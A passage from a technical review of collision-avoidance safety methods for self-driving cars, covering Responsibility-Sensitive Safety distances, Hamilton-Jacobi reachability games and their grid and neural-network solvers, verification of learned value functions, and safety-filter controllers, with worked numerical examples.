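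A more cautious designer can assume that the other driver may brake hard but will stay in lane. This covers the most common emergency on a highway, but not a swerve. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) develops this idea into a set of rules. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* while at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They start from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They argue that drivers can't prepare for everything others might do and so make reasonable assumptions about the worst case, which RSS expresses as numbers.

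### The RSS following distance

Consider a robot car following a human car in a single lane. RSS assumes that the front car brakes no harder than b_f. During its response time ρ, the rear car may still be accelerating at up to a, and after that it brakes at b_r or harder. If the cars' speeds are v_r and v_f, the smallest safe gap between them is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_r) − v_f² / (2 b_f),

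or zero if this comes out negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has then reached, and the last is the front car's stopping distance.

Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s. The response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car can accelerate at 3 m/s² and then brakes at 4 m/s², and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The gap is

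10 + 0.375 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 metres,

or just over two seconds of driving.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) gives a clear version of the proof. In the worst case, the front car brakes at its limit the whole time, and the rear car accelerates as hard as possible until its response time is over. Because the rear car brakes more gently than the front car, the gap is smallest either at the start or when the rear car has stopped. If the cars aren't touching at either moment, they never touch in between.

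The proof fails if the rear car brakes harder than the front car. Suppose the rear car is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s² with no delay, while the front car is travelling at 15 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². The formula gives a gap of zero because the rear car would stop in the shorter distance. But the rear car gains 3.1 metres before the speeds match, so it would hit the front car if it started any closer. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest setting a higher b_r for robot cars because they can brake more effectively than typical human drivers, but this is fine only if b_r stays below b_f.

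Most of the 43-metre gap comes from assuming that the rear car brakes gently, at 4 m/s², which Hasuo describes as comfortable rather than emergency braking. If it braked at 7 m/s², the gap would be 18 metres. A higher b_f covers more of what the front car might do but requires a longer gap. If b_f is infinite, the rear car has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and the gap grows to 68 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that normal traffic would then be impossible.

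Hasuo also notes that RSS excludes some physically possible events, such as a comet hitting the front car and stopping it instantly. A more ordinary example is a front car that hits a stationary lorry. It would decelerate at much more than 8 m/s², and the car behind could hit it despite having kept the full RSS distance.

### RSS when cars are side by side

RSS has a similar rule for sideways distance. It assumes that both cars accelerate towards each other during the response time and then brake until they stop moving sideways. A situation is dangerous only if the lengthwise and sideways distances are both too small. Cars driving abreast are always too close lengthwise, so their safety depends on the sideways distance.

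That distance can be short. Suppose neither car is drifting, the response time is 0.5 seconds, and the limits on sideways acceleration and braking are both 1 m/s² (invented values). Each car moves a quarter of a metre, so the cars need half a metre between them plus a small margin. Two cars 1.9 metres apart in adjacent lanes easily meet this requirement.

If the human driver then swerves at 4 m/s² and keeps going, that driver has broken the rules and RSS holds them responsible. RSS still requires the robot car to take evasive action if it can do so without causing another accident. But it lets the robot car plan that action as if the other car will continue its current manoeuvre, and it doesn't guarantee that an escape will exist. A worst-case backward reachable set is meant to keep an escape available.

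When the robot car follows a human car at the same speed in a straight line, however, the worst-case game requires almost no gap, whereas RSS with the numbers above requires 43 metres. The gap is small because the robot car in the game can brake as hard as the human car and starts braking at the same instant. The game uses worst-case behaviour for the other driver, but its model of the robot car is optimistic because it includes no response time and allows emergency braking at any moment. A designer who wants a realistic following distance would have to add a delay to the model or keep a separate rule for following.

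Wang and colleagues combine the two methods by using the RSS distances in place of a collision. Their set therefore contains the states from which the other car could force the robot car into a position that is dangerous under RSS. This adds a margin for response time, but it also makes one cautious assumption on top of another. Their formula also cubes the sideways term, so V no longer gives a distance in metres.

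### One game with different control sets

*Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) shows that these methods can all be written in the same form. The paper defines a safety concept as a rule that gives, for every traffic situation, a measure of how safe it is and the set of actions that each road user may take. It then describes each concept as a game between two cars, in which the designer chooses whether each car tries to raise or lower the measure of safety, which actions it can use, and how to score the outcome.

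If the score is always the distance between the cars, the concepts differ only in the first two choices.

| Safety concept | Robot car | Human car |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case game | Any feasible action, to avoid a collision | Any feasible action, to cause a collision |
| Forward reachable sets | Any feasible action, to cause a collision | Any feasible action, to cause a collision |
| Safety Force Field | Any approved way of stopping, to cause a collision | Any approved way of stopping, to cause a collision |
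| RSS | One fixed braking action | One fixed braking action |
| Contingency safety | Any feasible action, to stop without a collision | Depends on the version, such as keeping its speed or braking hard |
| Constant motion | Keeps its current speed and steering | Keeps its current speed and steering |

In the row for forward reachable sets, both cars seek a collision. No robot car tries to do this, but the assumption ensures that the game finds a pair of actions that would bring the cars together if one exists. The two cars' forward sets overlap exactly when there is such a pair.

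NVIDIA's Safety Force Field uses the same kind of game with far fewer actions. Each car has a set of approved procedures for stopping, and a state is safe only if both cars can begin to stop without colliding, whichever procedure each one uses.

Under RSS, each car has only one action, so there is no game to solve. The calculation finds the unsafe states separately for lengthwise and sideways motion and keeps those that appear in both. Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues leave out the response time for brevity, but a designer can restore it by letting the available actions change over time, so that the rear car accelerates first and then brakes. Their version covers the distance rules of RSS but not its rules on right of way or limited visibility.

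Leung's 2024 lectures classify the same concepts by whether the other driver can react to what the robot car does, and by whether the designer considers everything that driver might do or only part of it. In the worst-case game, the other driver can react and the designer considers everything they might do, while under constant motion the driver can't react and the designer considers only part of what they might do.

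The common form also makes it easy to create new concepts between these extremes. In one example from the 2021 paper, car A is about to merge into a lane where car B is already travelling fast. B has right of way, so the designer reduces how hard B can steer and accelerate in the calculation. A keeps its full range of steering and acceleration but has a lower top speed. The resulting unsafe set differs substantially from the one with equal limits, and it requires A to leave enough room when cutting in front of a faster car.

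In another example, the limits depend on speed. At top speed, each car can use only 20% of its steering range but all of its acceleration. At the lowest speed, it can use all of its steering range but only 20% of its acceleration. The steering limit is plausible because drivers rarely turn the wheel far at highway speed, but a panicking driver might.

Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues chose these limits by hand for illustration and hoped to learn better ones from driving data. They state that their framework doesn't determine which safety concept is best.

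## Computing the states from which a collision may be unavoidable

Once a designer has chosen the equations of motion, the limits on both cars and the measure of a collision, a computer can work out which states are unsafe. For the worst-case game, it must solve a partial differential equation in seven variables plus time, which took Leung and colleagues about 70 hours on a desktop processor. Later researchers have tried to shorten that time or handle more detailed models, often by giving up part of the guarantee.

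### Defining the set and the value function

Let s be the relative state of the two cars, a list of seven numbers in the Stanford model, and let C be the set of states in which the cars overlap. Time t counts up to zero, so t = −3 means that three seconds remain. Leung and colleagues define the backward reachable set as

A(t) = { s : ∃ u_H, ∀ u_R, ∃ τ ∈ [t, 0] such that s(τ) ∈ C }.

Here u_H and u_R are the policies of the human car and the robot car, and s(τ) is the state at time τ if the cars start from s at time t. The set contains the states from which some human policy leads to a collision by the end of the time horizon, whatever policy the robot car follows. Because a collision at any moment in the horizon counts, many papers call this a backward reachable tube and use "set" only when the collision must occur at the final moment.

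In this formula the human driver chooses before the robot car does. If the driver had to commit to a complete manoeuvre at the start, the robot car could plan around it, and the set would be too small. A policy avoids this problem because it is a rule for reacting rather than a fixed sequence of actions. In *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026), the human's strategy, δ, maps the robot car's controls to the human's controls. The strategy must be non-anticipative, which means that if two sequences of robot controls are identical up to some moment, the human's responses must also be identical up to that moment. The human can therefore react instantly to what the robot car is doing but cannot know what the car will do next.

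The value function V gives each state a number instead of a yes or no:

V(s, t) = inf_δ sup_{u_R} min_τ ℓ(s(τ)), for τ between t and 0.

The function ℓ is the distance between the two cars, which is negative when they overlap. Here, inf and sup are the minimum and maximum, or the limiting value where no exact minimum or maximum exists. V is therefore the smallest separation when the human tries to make it small and the robot car tries to keep it large. The backward reachable set consists of the states where V is zero or less.

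If V is above zero, then for each strategy the human might use, the robot car has a way to avoid a collision. Hirsch and colleagues note that this follows from the definition. But the robot car doesn't know which strategy the human is using, so it needs a way to choose its next action that works against all of them, which the HJI equation provides.

### The HJI equation

For the two-car game, the equation is

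min{ ∂V/∂t + H, ℓ(s) − V(s, t) } = 0, with V(s, 0) = ℓ(s),

where

H = max_{u_R} min_{u_H} ∇V · f(s, u_R, u_H).

In the formula for H, u_R and u_H are the actions that the robot car and the human-driven car take at one moment. The function f contains the equations of motion and gives the rate at which each of the seven numbers changes. ∇V is the list of the seven slopes of V, each of which measures how much V changes when one of the numbers increases slightly. Multiplying each slope by the matching rate and adding the results gives ∇V · f, the rate at which V changes as the cars move. H is the highest value of ∇V · f that the robot car can achieve when the human responds as harmfully as possible.

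In H, the human chooses an action after the robot does, as in the definition of V. Choosing second gives the human no advantage in the Stanford model, because the two cars' controls appear in separate terms of f, so the best robot action is the same whatever the human does at that moment.

The condition V(s, 0) = ℓ(s) means that when no time remains, the worst-case separation is the current one. A solver starts there and works backward in small steps of length Δ:

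V(s, t − Δ) ≈ V(s, t) + Δ · min(0, H).

If H is negative, the human can use the extra time to reduce V. If H is positive, V stays the same, because V is the smallest separation over the whole period and a longer period cannot increase it.

After enough steps, V may stop changing. ∂V/∂t is then zero, so the equation requires H to be at least zero in every state. This means that at each moment the robot car has an action that keeps V from falling, whatever the human does. If V starts at 2 metres and the robot car keeps choosing such actions, V never drops below 2 metres. The equation also requires ℓ, the distance between the cars, to be at least as large as V, so the cars stay at least 2 metres apart. The robot car only needs to know the current state to choose these actions.

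This argument assumes that V has a slope everywhere, but value functions usually have kinks. Mathematicians therefore use a broader notion of solution, called a viscosity solution. Hirsch and colleagues prove, under fairly weak assumptions, that the value function is the only continuous viscosity solution of the equation.

### A car-following example

In an invented example that can be solved by hand, a robot car follows a human-driven car in a single lane, and neither can swerve. The robot car's speed is v_r, the human-driven car's is v_h, and both can brake at up to a = 6 m/s². The worst the human can do is brake fully until the car stops, and the robot car's best response is to do the same.

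The robot car then needs v_r²/(2a) metres to stop, and the human car needs v_h²/(2a). If the robot car is faster, the gap is smallest when both have stopped, so

V = gap − (v_r² − v_h²)/(2a).

If the robot car is not faster, the gap is already as small as it will get, and V equals the gap.

At 12 m/s for the robot car and 8 m/s for the human car, the formula subtracts (144 − 64)/12 = 6.67 metres from the gap. With a gap of 8 metres, V is 1.33 metres, and the robot car can always stop in time. With a gap of 5 metres, V is −1.67 metres, and the human can force a crash.

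The HJI equation gives the same answer. The slopes of V are 1 for the gap, −v_r/a for the robot car's speed and v_h/a for the human car's speed. The gap changes at v_h − v_r, and the speeds change at the two accelerations, u_r and u_h. So

dV/dt = (v_h − v_r) − v_r u_r/a + v_h u_h/a.

The human lowers the rate of change of V most by choosing u_h = −a, and the robot car raises it most by choosing u_r = −a. The rate is then v_h − v_r + v_r − v_h = 0, so V stays constant while both cars brake fully. V also stays constant after the human car has stopped, because v_h is zero and the remaining terms, −v_r + v_r, cancel.

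If the human brakes fully and the robot car holds its speed, V falls at v_r, which is 12 m/s, so each tenth of a second of delay reduces the margin by 1.2 metres. If the robot car brakes fully and the human does not brake, V rises at 8 m/s.

With a one-second horizon, the critical gap is only 4 metres, because the cars get 4 metres closer every second while both are braking. It reaches its full 6.67 metres with a two-second horizon, by the end of which the robot car has stopped.

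### Solving the equation on a grid

When the cars can also steer, no simple formula gives V, so the standard method is to store V at a grid of points, estimate its slopes from neighbouring points, calculate H and take a small step backward in time. Leung and colleagues used a C++ program called BEACLS with the following grid.

| State | Range | Points | Spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human car's position ahead | −15 to 15 m | 13 | 2.5 m |
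| Human car's position to the left | −5 to 5 m | 13 | 0.83 m |
| Difference in heading | −90° to 90° | 9 | 22.5° |
| Robot car's forward speed | 1 to 12 m/s | 9 | 1.4 m/s |
| Robot car's sideways speed | −2 to 2 m/s | 9 | 0.5 m/s |
| Robot car's yaw rate | −1 to 1 rad/s | 9 | 0.25 rad/s |
| Human car's speed | 1 to 12 m/s | 9 | 1.4 m/s |

The grid has 13 × 13 × 9⁵, or about 10 million, points. At every point and every step, the program has to find the best robot action and the worst human action. The human's controls enter the equations linearly, so the worst action is always at a limit, such as full braking or the sharpest possible turn (known as bang-bang control). The robot car's tyre forces are not linear, so the program tries a range of steering angles and forces and keeps the best.

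The 70-hour computation used this grid and an eight-core processor. Leung and colleagues also computed a set for the robot car and a roadside wall, which needs only five state variables because there is no second car and the position along the wall doesn't matter. That grid has 21 × 9⁴ points, or about 138,000, and the computation took 40 minutes.

Every extra state multiplies the number of grid points. If the time per point stayed the same, adding an eighth state with nine points would increase the computing time from 70 hours to 26 days, and adding a ninth would increase it to almost eight months. Halving the spacing in all seven dimensions would give about 890 million points, and because the time step has to shrink along with the spacing, the calculation would take about 17 months. This growth, known as the "curse of dimensionality", is why most grid-based studies use no more than five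 states.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview with a software tutorial, points out that the grid must also extend far enough to contain the whole set. The Stanford grid passes a rough check. With the car's real braking limit of 8.6 m/s², a robot car at 12 m/s needs a gap of 8.3 metres behind a human car at 1 m/s. Adding a car length of 4.5 metres puts their centres 12.8 metres apart, within the grid's 15-metre limit.

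The unsafe set is pear-shaped when the cars are side by side at similar speeds, because the robot car can swing its front out of the way faster than its rear. If the human car is faster and pointing towards the robot car's path, the unsafe set lies in front of the human car, because the robot car may not get clear in time.

### Looking up the answer and the error from a coarse grid

On the road, the controller finds the grid cell that contains the current state and interpolates linearly between the values stored at the cell's corners to estimate V and its slopes. A seven-dimensional cell has 128 corners, but reading their values takes very little time.

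The grid cells are large compared with a car, so interpolating between grid points can make a collision look safe. For example, two parallel cars, each 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, overlap by 13 centimetres at one corner when their centres are 4.3 metres apart lengthwise and 1.67 metres apart sideways. The nearest grid points lengthwise are at 2.5 metres, where the overlap is also 13 centimetres, and at 5 metres, where the cars are half a metre apart. Interpolating between these values gives a separation of +32 centimetres, an error that is present before the solver takes its first step.

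Errors can also make the car too cautious, which is less serious but still misplaces the computed boundary. In the car-following example, V has a kink where the two cars' speeds are equal. With the Stanford grid's speed spacing, interpolating V when both cars are travelling at 11.3 m/s would give a value about 65 centimetres too low.

A finer grid reduces these errors, but *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) stresses that the solution becomes exact only as the spacing approaches zero. At any practical spacing, the computed set is not guaranteed to contain the true one. For some solvers, a theorem by Crandall and Lions bounds the error in proportion to the square root of the time step, so halving the bound requires a time step one quarter as long. If the grid spacing shrinks by the same factor, a seven-dimensional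 grid needs 4⁷, or about 16,000, times as many points.

*DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) cites the Stanford calculation as an example of a coarse grid on which the value function "quickly accumulates numerical errors". Leung and colleagues acknowledge that their grid is coarse by the standards of the field and may have affected their test results. The equation proves that an escape exists wherever the exact V is above zero. But the car's computer stores a table of approximate values of V with no known error bound, so the proof does not strictly apply to the car.

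### Replacing the grid with a neural network

DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns V. Bansal and Tomlin train it without any solved examples. At each step, the program picks about 65,000 random states and measures how far the network is from satisfying the HJI equation:

loss = |V(s, 0) − ℓ(s)| + λ · |min{ ∂V/∂t + H, ℓ(s) − V(s, t) }|.

The first term applies only at time zero, and λ balances the two terms. Without the first term, the network could satisfy the equation by returning −10 metres for every state, because a constant's slopes are all zero. Training begins at time zero and gradually moves to earlier times, much as a grid solver does. The network uses sine functions instead of ReLU, the function made of two straight pieces that most networks use. H depends on the slopes of V, and a ReLU network represents those slopes poorly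 because they jump from one piece to the next.

The table gives the training times on a single GPU.

| Problem | States | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, relative position and heading | 3 | 16 hours |
| The same game with each vehicle described separately | 6 | 17 hours |
| Three vehicles | 9 | 20 hours |
| Two cars passing a stranded vehicle | 10 | 25 hours |

Increasing the number of state variables from three to six barely changed the training time, because the game is the same and V is no more complicated. On the three-variable problem, which has a known solution, the network misclassified 0.43% of the volume.

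Engineers usually compute an unsafe set for each pair of vehicles and combine the sets. But a pursuer can sometimes force two other vehicles into each other from a state outside every pairwise set. The network for the three-vehicle problem, which models all three vehicles together with nine state variables, found such states.

DeepReach still has no guarantee of accuracy, and Bansal and Tomlin say that errors in the network are inevitable. *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2024) proves that, under certain technical conditions, the network's V approaches the true V everywhere if the training loss approaches zero. In practice training stops at a loss above zero, and the theorem doesn't determine how wrong the network is when training stops.

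### Checking what the network has learned

Measuring the network's errors and leaving a margin for them can restore some assurance. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) uses random samples to estimate a bound on the error and enlarges the unsafe set to match. A follow-up, *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023), provides the check that later studies use. In outline, a program counts a state as safe only if V exceeds some margin, draws random states from those it counts as safe, and simulates what happens from each.

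More tests give a stronger result. If a set has a failure rate above 1%, the chance that 2,300 random tests all succeed is less than 0.99²³⁰⁰, or about one in 10 billion. If they do all succeed, an engineer can be extremely confident that the failure rate is 1% or lower. But the set may still contain states that lead to a crash, and a hostile driver could steer towards them. The simulation must also choose the other driver's manoeuvres, and if it misses the most dangerous one, the set will look safer than it is.

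Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, use this check on a network that learns without calculating the slopes of V. For each control, their program simulates one short step at the upper limit and one at the lower limit, then chooses the limit that leads to the better value of V. They also divide the horizon into short windows and train a separate network for each, starting with the last window and freezing each network before training the one for the preceding window.

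On a ten-state version of the stranded-vehicle problem, training took about an hour, although the paper credits most of the gain in speed to its software. The trained policy failed in 286 of 100,000 simulations that started from ordinary traffic positions. The check certified this entire region of starting positions, because a failure rate of 0.3% is below the 1% limit. An improved version of DeepReach took five hours and a reinforcement-learning method took six, and the check could not certify any part of the sets they learned. The two cars in this problem cooperate, so the result does not show that the method can handle a driver who is trying to crash.

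Feng and colleagues also tested networks on problems with 40 and 80 state variables. The networks accepted about 2% of the states they should have rejected. The researchers could measure this error because the test problem splits into simple parts with a known solution, but this structure also makes it much easier than a traffic problem with 80 state variables would be.

A stricter check is to prove that the network satisfies the HJI equation to within a chosen error throughout a region. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) does this with a solver that either proves the statement or finds a counterexample, and it trains the network further on any counterexamples. It also shows how the error in the equation limits the error in V. A successful proof covers every state in the region, with no allowance for a small share of failures.

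*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) also trains on counterexamples, found by searching for states from which the system can leave the supposedly safe set. On every benchmark, this made the certified region larger and the certification faster. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) estimates V from random samples instead of using a network. With a probability the user chooses, every misclassified state lies in a band of known width around the boundary. A car could treat the whole band as unsafe, so such a bound is more useful to a controller than a low average error.

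Researchers are also improving the training. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) describes networks that have the correct value at time zero built into their structure, and others that start from approximate MPC solutions. These changes can make V more accurate, but engineers still need a separate check to know how accurate it is.

### One value function for many conditions

A stored value function is valid only for the friction and other conditions used to compute it, and recomputing it takes hours. One solution is to give the network these conditions as extra inputs.

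Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, did this for a car that has to stay between the edges of a track. Their model has eight states, including the steering angle and the driving force, and its controls are the rates at which these two change, so it accounts for the time the steering takes to turn, which the Stanford model leaves out. The network's inputs also include the coefficient of friction, from 0.4 to 2.0, the strength of possible disturbances and the shape of the track for the next 254 metres. The network is trained using the method of Feng and colleagues with a 12-second horizon. The model leaves out other cars, which keeps the number of states manageable.

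In simulation, the flexible network kept the car on 11 tracks that were not in the training data, at every friction level tested. With a network trained only for a friction coefficient of 0.92, the car left the track in every trial at 0.4 and 0.6. On the 11 tracks, the car was at most 0.09 m/s slower with the flexible network than with networks trained for each specific track.

The result depends on a good estimate of friction. Errors of up to about 0.1 in the coefficient caused no failures. When the true coefficient was 0.92, an error of 0.2 in either direction made the car leave the track in about 40% of trials, and an error of 0.3 did so in about 90%. Underestimating friction caused failures even though it should be the cautious mistake. Sahin and colleagues explain that the controller then intervenes as though friction were low, and its commands can themselves take the car off the track.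 On slippery surfaces, overestimating friction was much worse than underestimating it. When the true coefficient was 0.72, an estimate of 0.92 led to failures in 73% of trials, compared with 17% for an estimate of 0.52.

Sahin and colleagues also tested the network on a full-size electric car. A professional driver tried to leave the track at speeds of up to 20.8 m/s, close to the limit of the tyres' grip, and the controller kept the car's centre of gravity inside the boundaries in every session. Only the centre of gravity counted, so a wheel could cross a boundary without being recorded as a failure. They call their value function uncertified and treat the track results as empirical evidence.

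*Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability* (Muenprasitivej and Aksaray, 2026) applies a similar idea to obstacles. Its network takes a new arrangement of obstacles and computes the corresponding set fast enough for planning while the robot moves. A statistical test then finds the largest part of that set that meets a chosen level of safety. The paper demonstrates the method on a simulated wheeled robot.

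### Solving the equation while driving

A modern GPU can solve the equation on a grid between control steps if there are few enough state variables. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, November 2026) presents a solver for two to four state variables. The table shows how long the solver took on a workstation GPU and on a Jetson AGX Thor, a small computer designed for robots.

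| Problem | Grid points | Workstation | Jetson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, 3 states | 51³ (about 133,000) | 8.9 ms | 28.9 ms |
| Two vehicles, 3 states | 101³ (about 1 million) | 102 ms | 355 ms |
| Pursuit and evasion, 4 states | 31⁴ (about 920,000) | 16.4 ms | 53.9 ms |
| Pursuit and evasion, 4 states | 51⁴ (about 6.8 million) | 222 ms | not reported |

A car with such a solver could update its set whenever its estimate of friction changed. The set would still have the usual grid errors. The fast version of the solver uses 32-bit numbers, which changed up to 0.1% of the cells in the four-state sets compared with 64-bit numbers. Weekly and Bayen recommend treating a thin band along the set's boundary as uncertain.

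Other numerical choices made a bigger difference. With default settings, Weekly and Bayen's four-state set was about 7% smaller than the one from a standard Stanford library on the same grid. The two programs handled the edges of the grid differently and smoothed V by different amounts. When Weekly and Bayen matched these settings, the difference fell below 1%. Both defaults are reasonable, so the 7% difference suggests how much a set can depend on numerical settings unrelated to the cars.

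Four state variables are too few for the car models in this field. The three-variable problem assumes that both vehicles travel at the same constant speed and can only turn, so it cannot represent braking. Even the simplified models of Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues have five state variables. Weekly and Bayen acknowledge that the computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables. For problems with more than four, they recommend using neural networks or splitting the problem into parts.

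Their timings suggest that the original 70 hours could be cut substantially. The seven-state grid has about one and a half times as many points as the largest grid in the table, which took less than a quarter of a second. Each point would need more computation, because the program has to estimate seven slopes and search over steering angles and tyre forces. A GPU version might still be fast enough for engineers to try finer grids or an eighth state offline.

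## Keeping the car out of those states while it follows its plan

After looking up V and its slopes, the controller must use them to choose steering, braking and acceleration commands that keep V above zero while changing the planned commands as little as possible.

### Switching to the avoidance command

The traditional solution is a switching controller. It follows the plan while V is above a small margin ε, and otherwise applies the optimal avoidance command

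u* = argmax_{u_R} min_{u_H} ∇V · f(s, u_R, u_H).

This is the robot car's command that achieves H in the HJI equation. Researchers also call this design a least restrictive filter because it does not restrict the plan until V reaches the margin.

The avoidance command depends only on the relative state, so once it takes over, the car does the same thing whether the planner was about to pass or give way. The command is also usually extreme. In the car-following example, where both cars can brake at up to 6 m/s², it is always full braking. Wang and colleagues point out that an abrupt stop on a highway can cause a rear-end collision, so overriding the plan may create a new danger.

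A switching controller can also flip rapidly between its two modes. Suppose the robot car is following at 12 m/s, the human car holds a steady 8 m/s, and V has just reached the margin. One 0.01-second cycle of full braking raises V by 8 centimetres, and the controller returns to the plan. If the plan is to hold 12 m/s, V falls by 4 centimetres per cycle and is back at the margin two cycles later. The controller would brake fully in one cycle out of three. Steady braking at 2 m/s² would have the same average effect and be far more comfortable, but a switching controller can't command it.

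The controller needs this margin because switching at exactly V = 0 would be safe only if it could react continuously. Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, explains that a real controller holds each command for a fixed interval, during which the car can enter the unsafe set. Engineers usually choose ε by trial and error, but the margin needed depends on the state. In the car-following example, if the robot car accelerates at 3 m/s² while the human brakes fully, V falls at one and a half times the robot car's speed. In one 0.01-second cycle, it falls by 18 centimetres at 12 m/s and 6 centimetres at 4 m/s.

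Borquez instead computes the boundary at which the controller switches to the avoidance command. The method treats the whole backward reachable set as the obstacle and finds every state from which the vehicle could enter it within one control interval if the planned command and the outside disturbance were both as harmful as possible. The controller switches when the vehicle enters this slightly larger set. In one simulated example with 0.2-second intervals, a small robot hit an obstacle when it switched at the original boundary but stayed clear when it switched at the expanded one. The proof relies on a continuous-time result for what happens after the switch, so it doesn't fully account for the avoidance command also staying fixed for a whole interval.

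### Safety as a constraint on the tracking controller

Leung and colleagues wanted a gentler intervention. Their controller is minimally interventional, which means that it keeps following the plan as closely as a safety constraint permits. The constraint is that the command must belong to the set of safety-preserving controls:

U(s) = { u_R : min_{u_H} ∇V · f(s, u_R, u_H) ≥ 0 }.

These commands keep V from falling, whatever the human does at that moment. Leung and colleagues argue that near the boundary the set of these commands "often contains more than just the optimal avoidance control". The controller could then choose the one that best fits the plan.

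They built the constraint into the tracking controller, which uses model predictive control (MPC). Every 0.01 seconds it works out steering and force commands for the next two seconds, applies the first and starts again. The two seconds consist of five steps of 0.01 seconds and ten of 0.2 seconds. To finish in time, the controller solves a quadratic program, an optimisation problem in which the cost has no terms more complicated than squares and all the constraints are linear. The cost of each step is its length multiplied by

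Δs² + Δψ² + e² + 0.1 × (steering rate)² + R × (rate of change of force)² + penalties.

Δs, Δψ and e are the errors in distance along the planned path, in heading and in sideways position, and R is a fixed weight. The constraints include the linearised equations of motion, limits on steering, force and speed, and a stability limit to prevent skidding.

The safety constraint is not linear, partly because braking and cornering share the tyres' grip. Leung and colleagues therefore approximate it with a tangent. They take the current command ũ and the worst human action, and calculate how the rate of change of V varies as the command moves away from ũ. The constraint becomes

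M · u_R + b ≥ 0,

where M is the derivative of ∇V · f with respect to the robot car's command and b = ∇V · f − M · ũ, both evaluated at ũ. A command consists of a steering angle and a force, so the permitted commands form a half-plane. The controller adds this constraint whenever V is at most 0.05 metres. In theory it only has to hold for the next command, but Leung and colleagues impose it on the first three steps to allow for their approximations.

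The tangent can permit commands that let V fall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that V falls at (1 − δ/10)² metres per second when the steering angle is δ degrees. With the wheels straight it falls at 1 m/s, and at 10 degrees it stops falling. The tangent at zero degrees reaches zero at 5 degrees, but V would still be falling at 0.25 m/s there. The controller recalculates the tangent in every cycle, so this error shrinks as the steering approaches the correct angle. Leung and colleagues argue that the error is also small because they limit how much the commands can change per step. The steering can turn by only about 0.2 degrees per cycle, but the optimisation problem in the paper has no such limit on the force, only a penalty for changing it quickly.

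The steering limit also means that the car may be unable to satisfy the constraint. In the invented example, it would take a quarter of a second to reach even 5 degrees. A quadratic program with constraints that it cannot meet has no solution, so Leung and colleagues add a slack variable σ:

M · u_R + b ≥ −σ, with σ ≥ 0.

The slack σ is the rate at which V may fall, as estimated from the tangent, and the objective includes a penalty of 500σ. If V falls at 1 m/s during the three steps, the penalty is 500 × 1 × 0.03 = 15, which equals the penalty for driving 2.7 metres to one side of the planned path for the full two seconds. Safety therefore usually far outweighs tracking, but the controller can still trade one against the other, as the interaction planner does.

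The theory guarantees that V won't fall if every command belongs to the exact set. The tangent or the slack can let the program choose a command outside that set, so the strict guarantee doesn't apply to the controller. Wang and colleagues, who adapted the method to highway traffic, also say that the strict guarantee doesn't apply when they simplify the constraint to solve the problem in real time.

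### How much freedom the constraint leaves

Even without these approximations, it is doubtful that the constraint leaves much choice. Once V no longer changes as the horizon gets longer, the HJI equation reduces to

min{ H, ℓ(s) − V(s) } = 0,

where ℓ is the current distance between the cars. One of the two terms must be zero. If V is less than ℓ, the worst moment still lies ahead, so H, the best rate of change of V that the robot car can guarantee, has to be zero. The best command then just keeps V constant, and any worse command lets it fall. The safety-preserving set therefore contains only the optimal avoidance command and any others that happen to do equally well.

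In the car-following example, when the robot car is travelling at 12 m/s and the human brakes fully, V changes at −12 − 2u_r metres per second, where u_r is the robot car's acceleration. This rate is zero only when u_r is −6 m/s², which is full braking, and any weaker braking makes V fall. The minimally interventional controller therefore brakes as hard as the switching controller.

When V equals ℓ, the cars are already as close as they will get in the worst case, so there can be a real choice. But the Stanford controller applies the constraint only when V is 0.05 metres or less, which in this case means the cars are within 5 centimetres of touching.

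*Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2021) sets out the same two cases. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) also finds that a safe command at the boundary must hold the rate of change at exactly zero, but still proposes a "smooth" least restrictive filter, which picks whichever of these commands is closest to the plan. The test case was a simulated rocket that had to reach a landing pad in time, which meant staying inside the set rather than outside it, as in collision avoidance. The smooth filter produced less abrupt commands than switching did.

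With an exact V, the two filters should almost always give the same command, because zero is the best rate available and only optimal commands achieve it. They probably differed in the rocket test because V came from a neural network and the simulation advanced in small time steps.

Something similar probably happened with the Stanford car, which drove more smoothly on the test track than it did with a switching controller. Errors in the coarse table can make the computed H greater than zero, which makes the set look larger than it is. The tangent and the slack also permit extra commands, and the penalties on sudden changes favour the gentler ones. If so, the ride was smoother largely because the controller let V fall a little, rather than because it chose among equally safe commands.

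### Letting V fall while there is room

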